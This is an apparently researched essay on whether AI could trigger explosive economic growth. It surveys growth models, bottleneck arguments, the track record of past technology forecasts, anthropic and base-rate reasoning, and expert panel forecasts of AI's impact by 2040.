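growth rate of technology = constant × A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, because each advance then adds more than enough research effort to make up for the easy ideas it uses up. If the two are equal, growth is steady. If β is larger, growth slows even though machines do all the research. The table shows how long each doubling of technology would take if growth started at 10% a year and λ were 1.

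| β | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.9 years | 4.1 years | 2.9 years |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 1.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years |

With β at 0.5, the doublings come so fast that technology reaches infinity after 20 years, which economists call a singularity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field takes this literally. The result means that growth could follow the curve for a while, perhaps through an enormous range, before something outside the model stopped it.

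If β were 3, as it is for the whole economy, this research loop would fail badly. But production has its own loop. In today's economy, investment adds machines without adding workers, so each extra machine has fewer people to run it and adds less output than the one before. If machines could do every job, including building more machines, that limit would disappear. Robots that could each build one copy of themselves in a year would double in number every year, even without new ideas. Trammell and Korinek, economists who reviewed this literature, conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

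The two loops are stronger together because anyone can use an idea without using it up, so twice as many machines with better ideas produce more than twice as much. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, shows that standard growth models therefore generally predict explosive growth once investment can produce more labour. However, robots need land and minerals, which neither loop can create.

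### From world history to AI laboratories

A similar loop may have run before. Michael Kremer found in 1993 that, over the very long run, economic growth had been roughly proportional to population. More people had more ideas, which let the land feed more people. In 2020 David Roodman of Open Philanthropy fitted a model with this kind of feedback, plus random shocks, to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. Its median forecast was that output would become infinite in 2047.

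Growth in recent decades has been slower than Roodman's model predicted. The usual explanation is that richer families began to have fewer children, so extra output stopped producing extra researchers. Money could buy AI systems that do research, which would restore the link. This explanation is reasonable, but the figures for ancient output are mostly guesses, and researchers derived many of them from population figures.

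In 2021, Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, judged explosive growth plausible this century if AI could do nearly all human work. He defined explosive growth as 30% a year, a rate at which the world economy would double every 2.6 years. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of such growth at about even if automation is nearly complete.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applied Jones's equation to a decade in which AI research effort overtakes human effort and keeps growing far faster than human effort ever has. In this scenario, total factor productivity rises about fiftyfold, the equivalent of more than 300 years of progress at the usual pace. That figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that nothing except research effort limits progress.

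Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which better software speeds up chip design, better chips speed up software research, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation that follows recent trends in AI, automating all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

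*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) looks more closely at software research. Jones's equation treats researchers as interchangeable, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power yields on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, while improving capability alone spreads the same computing power over more tasks, so less gets done on each.

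Progress accelerates only if capability and efficiency each double more than once for every doubling of cumulative research effort. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 doublings for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). In simulations that drew values at random from the uncertain ranges, AI research set off a self-sustaining acceleration 49% of the time. This never happened in the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress, but it happened in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

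Tadepalli deliberately leaves out the computing power that researchers need for training models and running experiments, so the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes how, if research needs thinking and experiments in fairly fixed proportions, a million extra AI researchers would mostly be waiting to use the same machines.

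Ord raises a related difficulty, which is that each pass through the loop takes time. Suppose developers need three months to build each AI system, and the first new system is twice as capable as the last, the next four times, then eight and sixteen times. The total gain after a year is 1,024-fold. That is faster than exponential growth, but it never becomes infinite on any date. A true singularity would require the time per loop to shrink toward zero, and training runs and experiments seem unlikely to become that short. The objection removes the infinity from the models, but still leaves room for a thousandfold gain in a year.

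### Weak links

In 2019, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones gave the main reply to forecasts of explosive growth. They accepted that growth could explode if AI fully automated both production and research, but emphasised that until then the tasks left to people could hold growth back.

Suppose a laboratory project takes ten months, nine for planning, programming and analysis and one for growing cells. If AI cuts the nine months to nothing, the project takes one month. The laboratory is then ten times as fast, but further improvements in AI will not speed it up unless someone finds a way to grow the cells faster.

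Jones and Tonetti derive a similar limit for the whole economy. They imagine that AI makes some tasks free and unlimited and leaves all the others as they were:

output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of GDP now spent on the tasks that AI takes over. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At 0, more of one task cannot make up for less of another at all, as with left and right shoes, and at 1, no task is essential. The laboratory corresponds to a σ of 0.5, and Jones and Tonetti use 0.3.

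| Tasks that become free and unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | +19% | +50% | 3.4 times |
| 90% of the economy | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

So an AI that did all of the country's thinking, perfectly and at no cost, would raise GDP by 19% at the preferred value of σ. The rest of the economy, from plumbing to steel, would limit the gain. Similarly, when American farm productivity rose enormously, food became cheap, and farming shrank to about 1% of GDP while people spent their money on things that were still hard to produce.

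The table also shows how much the results depend on σ, which nobody can measure for an economy in which AI does all the cognitive work. Past estimates come from much smaller changes. The formula also assumes that everyone who used to do cognitive work stays idle, though many would presumably take other jobs and raise output there. It further assumes that unlimited cognitive work would not improve plumbing or steelmaking, although making such improvements is part of what engineers do.

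Jones and Tonetti drop this last assumption in a second model, in which automation helps produce ideas and ideas help automate more tasks. They run it in two versions:

- **AI continues past patterns.** Machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do, as they have in American business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be if growth stayed constant.
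- **The whole economy becomes like the computer industry.** The gap is 9.5 points a year. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

The slow version comes close to an explosion. Jones and Tonetti measure how strongly growth feeds on itself, with an explosion occurring above 1. The slow version scores 0.95 and the fast version 2.06. At 0.95, growth eventually climbs to 19% a year, though only in the very distant future. The slow version also follows nearly the same path for 75 years whether machines end up doing every task or never manage the last few. Economists could therefore learn little from several more decades of ordinary growth about where automation finally leads.

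The historical data behind both versions are shaky. Jones and Tonetti estimated automation in each industry by having ChatGPT list the tasks and judge how far each had been automated, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people in American business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The fast version also starts with growth of 4.2% a year in 2020, about twice the actual US rate since then.

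Critics who expect faster growth than Jones mostly dispute his assumptions about the pace of automation, not his equations. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 because machines will take over tasks sooner than Jones allows. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. The pace of automation also explains how Davidson and colleagues get a singularity in six years from similar theory. They include bottlenecks too, but find that these do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

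Even with weak links, AI could outdo any single earlier technology. If output rose tenfold over 20 years and then stopped accelerating, growth would have averaged 12% a year, while steam at its peak added about 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. Jones adds that weak links might delay AI's benefits without delaying its dangers, since someone who wants to do harm only has to break one link. A hacker with a superhuman programming tool could attack the financial system long before AI had automated the rest of the economy.

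### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect bottlenecks, but in institutions. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay divides the path from a new AI method to an economic effect into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms adopt them, and organisations then change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit. A company can release a better model overnight, but a hospital that wants to use it must buy a product, retrain its staff, satisfy a regulator and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

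The later stages can also slow the earlier ones. In a talk for the World Bank, Narayanan argued that AI has already learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Self-driving cars took decades because developers could discover many rare situations only by putting cars on the road, and they could not put many there until the cars were fairly safe. If most valuable work is like driving, adoption limits how fast AI can improve.

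Narayanan and Kapoor say that this causal argument would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI systems. They describe their picture as the median outcome, not a certainty. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue something similar in their November 2026 essay. They call AI transformative and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, without assuming that this ends in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They expect the pace of transformation to depend mainly on how quickly people and organisations change.

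The evidence on diffusion mostly supports them so far. Chatbots spread very quickly, but most people use them for a small part of their work, and programmers who write code much faster with AI release only somewhat more software. Their argument is weakest for AI companies themselves. An AI that improves AI research does not have to spread through hospitals and banks first, because the company that built it already has the computers, the staff and a strong motive to use it. New firms built around AI may also avoid some of the delay, since they have no old ways of working to change.

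Researchers who expect much faster change focus on this loop inside the laboratories. The forecasting group AI Futures Project built its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* around it. In the scenario, AI takes over more and more of one company's research, and each system helps build its successor.

According to Tadepalli, the group's model, like Jones's equation, represents research effort as a single quantity. It therefore does not separate progress in efficiency from progress in capability, though a shortage of either could slow the loop. AI might speed up the research tasks it does well for a year or two and then leave people to do the ones it does badly.

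The two camps' views overlap. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which AI has an economic effect comparable to the internet's and still fails at some routine tasks through at least 2029. Both camps could be right if laboratories have superhuman AI researchers in 2028 while output per hour grows at 2% or 3% a year because the rest of the economy has not caught up. Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong if growth jumped within a few years after that, and the AI Futures Project would be wrong if the superhuman researchers did not appear.

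### Can AI do research?

All the models of explosive growth depend on AI that can do research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that AI is on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research and development within a few years. AI already writes most of the code at the companies that develop it, but writing code is only part of research.

AI has had some success with the other parts. *Understanding AI* reported that it has already had a big impact on mathematics, and Ord gives some examples from AI research, which he calls minor. Researchers have used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks and to run experiments that improve AI systems step by step. In 2022 Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues used it to design a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers that neural networks work with.

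Tadepalli relies on more systematic evidence from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI. METR gives models software and research tasks that take a skilled person a known amount of time, and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. For the best models, that length has doubled every four to seven months, so after a year it is between three and eight times as long. A laboratory would want a researcher to succeed more than half the time. But if the tasks that a model completes reliably are a tenth as long and lengthen at the same pace, they would be as long as the tasks it now completes half the time in one to two years.

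AI companies also report that AI speeds up their research. Tadepalli points out that each company publishes different statistics, which may not be the ones that matter for predicting an intelligence explosion. For example, a company whose programmers write twice as much code may not be learning twice as much from its experiments.

Success in mathematics may not carry over to all research, because mathematics is unusually easy to check. A program such as Lean can verify a formal proof, so an AI can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. Developers can also train a model on its successes without having a mathematician mark each answer. Much of this should also apply to programming and chip design, where tests show whether the code or design works.

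Researchers can also check many results in AI research, by measuring how much a training method improves a model. But testing a training method means training a model, which takes much more computing power than verifying a proof, so an AI with a limited computing budget gets far fewer attempts and has to choose them well. AI's success in mathematics will therefore probably carry over more readily to experiments that need little computing power than to the most demanding ones, such as the largest training runs.

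Famous mathematical problems are also already chosen and clearly stated. Mathematicians had agreed for centuries on exactly what Fermat's last theorem meant and that it was worth proving before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. AI researchers often spend months working out which question to ask, and may not agree afterwards on whether the answer was interesting. Jones similarly points out that computers do matrix calculations extremely fast, but people still decide which calculation to do and which hypothesis to test. This explanation is consistent with the widening gap that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see between checkable and open-ended work.

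That gap affects Tadepalli's capability estimate of 3.45, which he derived from METR's figures. If AI improves more slowly at choosing questions and judging results, the estimate is too high, and people could remain the bottleneck for longer than he expects.

How much that would slow progress depends on what share of research those activities make up. If they are a tenth of the work, automating everything else could make research up to ten times as fast, and a decade of progress might take a year if there were enough computers for the experiments. If they are half, research could at most double in speed. The share is hard to measure because researchers do much of their judging while they write code and look at results.

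## Base rates and earlier claims about era-defining technologies

Models of explosive growth show what could follow if AI did nearly all work, but not how likely that is. One way to estimate the likelihood is to start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in a set of similar past cases (the reference class). Sceptics make two such arguments. One is that people have often wrongly said a technology would define an era. The other is that very few of the people who ever live can live at the most important time in history, so we probably don't.

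### Nuclear power, space travel, biotechnology and nanotechnology

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Uranium was cheap, but reactors proved expensive, and nuclear power now supplies about a tenth of the world's electricity. More careful forecasters also expected too much. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) quotes a 1967 forecast that installed power in the European Economic Community would grow a hundredfold, from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. The starting figure is so low that it must refer to nuclear plants. By 2000 the European Union, with more than twice as many member countries, had about 120,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity. Few industries grow thirtyfold in 30 years, but that capacity was still only a third of the forecast.

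Space travel fell further short of predictions. In 1969, a few weeks after the first Moon landing, a US government task force said that astronauts could reach Mars in the 1980s. Five years later the physicist Gerard O'Neill suggested that a colony of 10,000 people could be living in space by 1988. Nobody has been to Mars or built such a colony, and the International Space Station usually has a crew of seven.

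Satellites became essential to navigation and weather forecasting, and NASA's engineers were fairly good at predicting what their own equipment could do. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 28 forecasts from the agency's *Outlook for Space* and found that 19 had come true at roughly the right time. Predicting what spacecraft would be able to do seems to have been easier than predicting how they would change people's lives.

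In 1998 the writer Jeremy Rifkin published a book called *The Biotech Century*. When scientists completed a first draft of the human genome in 2000, President Bill Clinton said it would revolutionise the treatment of most, if not all, diseases. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that within ten years genomics and related fields would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. The programmer Dan Luu, who has graded many futurists' predictions, points out that American life expectancy was then rising by only about 0.2 years a year. It rose by roughly two years over the following decade.

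Some of the promised medicine arrived later than promised. Messenger RNA vaccines have saved many lives since 2020, and regulators approved the first gene-editing treatment in 2023. The century has 74 years left, so only the claims that set a deadline have failed.

Clinton launched a national programme for nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules, in the same year as the genome announcement. He spoke of materials ten times as strong as steel and of finding tumours only a few cells in size, though he warned that some of this could take 20 years or more. The US National Science Foundation expected a market of $1 trillion a year by about 2015. The market easily passed that figure if every phone counts at its full price because its chip has nanoscale parts, but it was far smaller if only those parts count. Nanotechnology became an ordinary part of chemistry and chip-making,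 and hardly anyone now says that we live in the nanotechnology age. Yet in 2005 Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar included it in their historical list of 24 general purpose technologies, which makes the list partly a forecast.

Experts have also badly underrated some technologies. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* cites wireless telephony and computers as examples, and notes that the success of some technologies surprised even their inventors. Ken Olsen, who ran the computer maker DEC, doubted that people would want a computer at home. In the early 1980s, consultants reportedly told the telephone company AT&T to expect about 900,000 American mobile phone users by 2000. The actual number was over 100 million, more than 100 times the forecast, whereas the European nuclear forecast was off by a factor of three.

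People have long made such claims about AI. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. He was clearly wrong about the date, but the same prediction for 2045 would not seem foolish now. A missed date is therefore only weak evidence about whether a technology will eventually matter.

### How often long-range forecasts come true

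Scoring every forecast on a list is a fairer test of forecasting than picking out a few famous failures or successes. The best-known list is from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

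About 45% passed. The futurist Andy Hines later regraded the list, aiming to be strict, and found that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% were close. The panel gave some of its highest ratings to cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, and some of its lowest to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and generating power.

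A score of 45% is not bad for bold forecasts, but Kahn and Wiener were much more confident than that. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would accept even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, uses this to infer their confidence in the main list. The top of that range, odds of five to one on, is a probability of 83%, so they must have thought each item on the main list was likelier than that. They should therefore have expected at least 83 of the 100 forecasts to come true, and about 45 did.

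About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in each of the other eight fields, which included health, materials, aerospace and defence. The economist John Kay saw the same pattern and concluded that electronics had misled people about how fast everything else was changing. Albright attributes the difference to sustained trends in the underlying technology. As chips became cheaper, more people could experiment with them, and their inventions paid for further improvements. AI has benefited from the same fall in computing costs, so forecasts of its capabilities may deserve more trust than forecasts about medicine did in 1967.

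Forecasts of economic effects probably deserve less confidence. Mullins's study, which Open Philanthropy commissioned, covers subjects other than technology. It counted a forecast as correct if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time span, so a 1970 forecast of an event in 2000 was correct if the event happened between 1991 and 2009.

| Subject | Forecasts checked | Correct |
|---|---|---|
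| Population | 135 | 56 |
| Technology | 128 | 47 |
| Economy | 91 | 17 |
| Energy | 32 | 10 |
| Natural resources | 25 | 10 |
| Environment | 24 | 7 |

Fewer than one in five economic forecasts came true. Forecasts that extended a numerical trend did best, with 48% correct, compared with 16% of those based on expert opinion. The gap may be weak evidence about experts in general, because nearly all of the expert forecasts came from one 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Muehlhauser lists that study's forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 among those too vague to judge.

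### What these scores leave out

Of the 761 forecasts that seemed specific enough to assess, Mullins's team could check only 435. The rest may have been better or worse, but they are probably not a random sample, because forecasts about things that governments count are easier to check. Open Philanthropy also chose the source documents partly for their rigour, so the average forecast of the time was probably worse than the ones in the study.

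Luu has the opposite problem, because he began with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and people may become well known for making dramatic claims. He scored the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% accuracy. Luu then added some better forecasters from memory, which he acknowledges could bias the comparison. Grading matters at least as much as selection. Kurzweil's supporters credit him with 86% accuracy, but Luu graded the same predictions and got 7%.

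A forecaster's score also depends on how difficult the forecasts were. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100% in Luu's survey, mostly by making conservative predictions and betting against people who expected dramatic change. He now has a bet with Holden Karnofsky that runs to the end of 2044. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan says he expects AI to resemble electricity or the internet and to take decades to have its full effect. A forecaster who always bets against dramatic change will usually be right, but would have been wrong about the Industrial Revolution.

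None of these studies measures how often technologies that people call era-defining turn out to define an era. Albright's panel judged whether an innovation had arrived, not how much it mattered, so satellite television counted for as much as the computer. To get the right base rate, someone would have to collect claims made in, say, 1900 and 1950 before knowing which had come true. Memory is a poor substitute because correct predictions come to seem obvious and are forgotten. People still laugh at Strauss but have mostly forgotten the many Victorians who correctly said that electricity would change everything.

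The record of earlier claims about era-defining technologies is a good reason to distrust predicted dates and confident numerical forecasts for AI. It is weaker evidence that AI will turn out like nanotechnology, because nanotechnology never reached a billion users, as AI has.

### The temporal Copernican principle

Copernicus argued that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, and cosmologists now assume more generally that we don't observe the universe from a privileged place. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), the writer Freddie deBoer proposed making the same assumption about our place in history. He takes human existence to last 300,000 years, including 50,000 still to come. A 100-year life covers 0.033% of that (he wrote 0.33% by mistake), so it seems very unlikely to overlap with the most important period. DeBoer adds that people naturally overrate their own time because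 they experience everything from inside it.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, tested this reasoning on the past. Humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported American missiles and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, disbelieved it. By this reasoning, the chance of that happening in deBoer's lifetime was about one in 3,000. But that figure treats every period of human history as equally likely, and nuclear weapons could hardly have appeared in the Stone Age.

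Alexander argues that deBoer's calculation works for asteroid strikes, which are spread evenly over time, but not for events that depend on population or progress. Great playwrights appear in proportion to the number of people, and about 7% of everyone who has ever lived is alive now. Inventions appear in proportion to economic and technological progress, much of which is recent.

Alexander notes that world output has grown from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion a year in deBoer's lifetime. Counting each doubling equally, he estimates that this growth is 20% of all progress so far. Other measures give lower figures, and he settles on a 15% chance that the greatest single advance to date falls in a given modern lifetime. Changes on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions have happened twice, so he doubles this to get about a 30% chance of another one.

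These numbers are uncertain. A tripling is a fifth of all proportional growth only if output has tripled five times, starting from about $0.5 trillion a year. World output reached that level many centuries before the Industrial Revolution but long after people began to farm. If the count starts with the first farmers, perhaps five million people producing $1,000 a year each, the share falls to about 11%. Alexander accepts that his figures could be wrong by a factor of two or three, but even then they would be at least a hundred times deBoer's.

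DeBoer's rejoinder, *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, objects that someone in the 1810s or 1910s had just as much reason to feel special. That is true, but many of those people would have been right. An American born in 1910 could expect to see antibiotics, nuclear weapons and a Moon landing. DeBoer's better objection is that daily life changed far more between 1910 and 1960, when most American homes got plumbing, electricity and refrigerators, than between 1960 and 2010. If progress has already slowed, we shouldn't assume that it will keep speeding up. However, this argument rests on evidence about recent decades, not on how long humanity has existed.

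DeBoer has since made his view easier to test by offering to bet Alexander that the economy will stay "normal" until February 2029, an offer Kling quotes in *AI and the Economy*. According to the terms listed by zeshen, a user of the forum LessWrong, deBoer would lose if US output grew by more than 35% in those three years. The economy could grow by 10% a year, about five times its usual rate, without reaching that threshold, so deBoer could win the bet despite growth that most economists would call extraordinary.

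### Are we living at the hinge of history?

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", because humanity will soon either destroy itself or become much safer. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, interprets this as a claim about influence, which he defines as how much good a person can expect to do by directly spending a given amount of money or effort. On this reading, people at the hinge are among the most influential who will ever live. MacAskill asks whether altruists should spend their money now or invest it for later. A fund returning 5% a year grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so spending now makes sense only if the present offers unusually good opportunities.

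MacAskill starts from a principle called the self-sampling assumption, which says that before looking at any evidence, you should treat yourself as a random member of the population:

prior probability of being among the top m people = m ÷ total number of people

If 100 trillion people will ever live, your chance of being among the million most influential is one in 100 million. Raising that chance to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times as likely if you are among them as if you are not, a ratio called the Bayes factor. MacAskill notes that a medical trial that just reaches statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, that statisticians call 100 "decisive", and that the case for living at the hinge of history rests on informal arguments. He also calls the claim "fishy". Reaching the conclusion that you are at the centre of history is a reason to suspect your reasoning,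 just as a pack of cards dealt in perfect order is a reason to suspect that nobody shuffled it.

His second argument, which doesn't depend on the prior, is that later generations may know better than we do how to use our money. An educated European in 1600 saw slavery as natural and believed that witches summoned storms. We would rather this person had left us money than spent it on the causes of the day, and our descendants may feel the same about us. This is persuasive as long as later generations can still change things. But if people soon build an AI that lets whoever controls it rule indefinitely, knowing more will not help those who come afterwards.

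Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, criticises both arguments and finds unresolved ambiguities in MacAskill's definition of influence. The definition makes the prior look especially low because it applies to individual people. Even if this were certainly the most important century, at most one in 8,000 of the eight billion people alive could be among the million most influential ever. Someone comparing technologies needs the probability for the century rather than for a random person living in it.

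Toby Ord suggested a different prior, known as a Jeffreys prior. In its simplest form, it treats the hinge as an event with some unknown chance of happening in each century. After n centuries without one, the chance for the next is:

1 ÷ (2n + 2)

This formula gives a chance of about one in 5,000 if we count all 2,500 centuries of human history, and about one in 240 if we count only the 120 or so since farming began. MacAskill objects that the answer depends too much on where the count starts, as these two figures show. The formula would also have given the first century a 50% chance. He thinks that reasons for expecting earlier people to be more influential should be treated as evidence instead of being built into the prior.

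### Growth that cannot last

MacAskill considers rapid economic growth the best such evidence. Karnofsky made the same point central to *The Most Important Century*, his 2021 essay series. He argues that we already live in a wild time, because the world economy cannot keep growing at close to its recent rate for long by historical standards. This is his reply to the common objection that the idea that AI could transform the world this century sounds too wild.

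The sum is simple. At 2% a year, the economy doubles every 35 years. After 10,000 years, it would be larger by a factor of:

1.02^10,000 ≈ 10^86

Our galaxy has roughly 10^67 atoms, so each atom would have to support about 10^19 economies the size of today's. Better technology can get more value out of the same materials, but surely not that much more. At 0.1% a year, which is closer to the pace before the Industrial Revolution, the economy would grow only about 22,000-fold in the same time.

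So growth at today's pace must end within 10,000 years, a short time compared with the 250,000 years humans have existed or the billion or so years the Earth should remain habitable. Growth could stagnate, collapse, or speed up for a while and hit the limits sooner. Karnofsky's argument rules out a future in which every century resembles the last one. The slowdown deBoer describes does not change this, because even growth of 1% a year is far too fast to last.

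The growth argument is much weaker as a case for this century in particular, an objection MacAskill raises himself. A billion years contains ten million centuries, so a random century has a one in ten million chance of being the most influential. Suppose, as MacAskill does for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in the period of fast growth. Spread over 100 centuries, that gives each a one in 1,000 chance, which is 10,000 times higher but still low. Only evidence about AI or some other specific danger can raise it much further.

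### How the reference class changes the answer

Most claims about AI are also more modest than the hinge of history. AI could outrank electricity without making anyone now alive one of the most influential people ever. Suppose the claim is that AI will bring about a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The rule for combining a prior with evidence is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × Bayes factor

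One possible reference class is the list of 24 general purpose technologies. Two of the 24 qualify if plant domestication set off the agricultural revolution and steam set off the industrial revolution, though historians dispute the role of steam. The odds before any evidence are then 1 to 11, a probability of about 8%. Moderately strong evidence, with a Bayes factor of 10, raises the odds to 10 to 11, a probability of about 48%.

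The table repeats the calculation with other reference classes. Three of its rows count such a change from any source in a century or a lifetime, so they slightly overstate the chance that AI will cause one.

| Reference class | Prior | After a Bayes factor of 10 | After a Bayes factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All centuries of human existence so far (2 in 2,500) | 0.08% | 0.8% | 7% |
| Centuries since farming began (2 in 120) | 1.7% | 14% | 63% |
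| General purpose technologies (2 in 24) | 8% | 48% | 90% |
| Alexander's share of economic progress | 30% | 81% | 98% |

With the same moderately strong evidence, the answer ranges from less than 1% to 81%. The first row is the hardest to defend, because it assumes a revolution is no more likely now than in the Stone Age. The last row may be too high, because it depends largely on the growth of the past two centuries, which may not continue. Under the remaining two rows, a sensible person could put the chance anywhere from one in seven to about one in two.

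The Bayes factor is also disputable, and MacAskill's worry about faulty reasoning limits how large it can be. If careful people would convince themselves of an equally good argument for an AI revolution one time in 20 even when none was coming, hearing such an argument has a Bayes factor of at most 20.

The strength of the evidence also depends on which possibilities are being compared. More than a billion people use chatbots, which would be very unlikely if AI were a technology that will soon be forgotten. But that many users is about what we would expect if AI were as important as the internet, so it hardly helps to show whether AI will matter as much as the Industrial Revolution. AI doing research with little human help is better evidence of that, because the internet never did so.

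## What experts, forecasters and the public expect

Deciding how far the evidence about AI should shift a forecast from the base rate is largely a matter of judgement. Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has collected such judgements about once a month from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It has twice asked the panel how AI will rank against earlier technologies by 2040. Experts most often expect something on the scale of electricity, and they put the chance of something bigger at about one in three.

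### The panel and the question

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys, in which 339 experts took part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The institute also surveys 60 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, and about 1,400 members of the American public. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, partly because the institute asks them to write down their reasons.

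The institute wanted people whom policymakers were likely to consult, so it drew up lists of much-cited researchers and staff at AI companies and think tanks, among others. The lists contained 4,013 names, and 280 of those people completed at least one survey. Other participants joined on a colleague's recommendation.

With so few taking part, the panel could be unrepresentative if people with strong views about AI were keener to join. There is some sign of this, as about 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about advanced AI, compared with 14% of those invited. But employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited and only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these and other differences, and the results hardly changed, though weighting can't correct for traits that nobody recorded,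 such as how exciting someone finds AI. The mix of professions seems to matter little, because economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts.

For the question about earlier technologies, panellists divide 100% among levels 5 to 10 of Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale to forecast AI's "net impact on human society" by the end of 2040. Electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at 9, and the institute adds the Industrial Revolution at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The word "net" makes the question ambiguous, because a panellist who expects enormous benefits and equally enormous harms could defend either a very high or a very low answer. The institute asked about catastrophes separately in a later survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

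### The answers in 2025 and 2026

The panel first answered in mid-2025 and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. In the second round, experts gave an average probability of 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That left 30% for level 7, the level of social media, or below. Superforecasters were very close to the experts, at 34%, 23% and 8.5%, while the public expected clearly less.

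The institute could also follow the same people over time, since 264 experts and superforecasters answered both rounds. This table shows how the mean level changed among people who answered twice:

| Group | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The share of these experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters had most often picked level 7 (38%), but by 2026 they most often picked level 8 (43%).

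Individual forecasts changed much more than the averages did. Over nine months, 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. Each level is supposed to represent a tenfold difference in effect, and it is hard to believe that a quarter of the participants learned enough in that time to justify such large revisions. Some of the changes were probably random variation in how people answered. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that surveying the same people repeatedly may help to separate real changes of mind from noise, but that will take more than two rounds.

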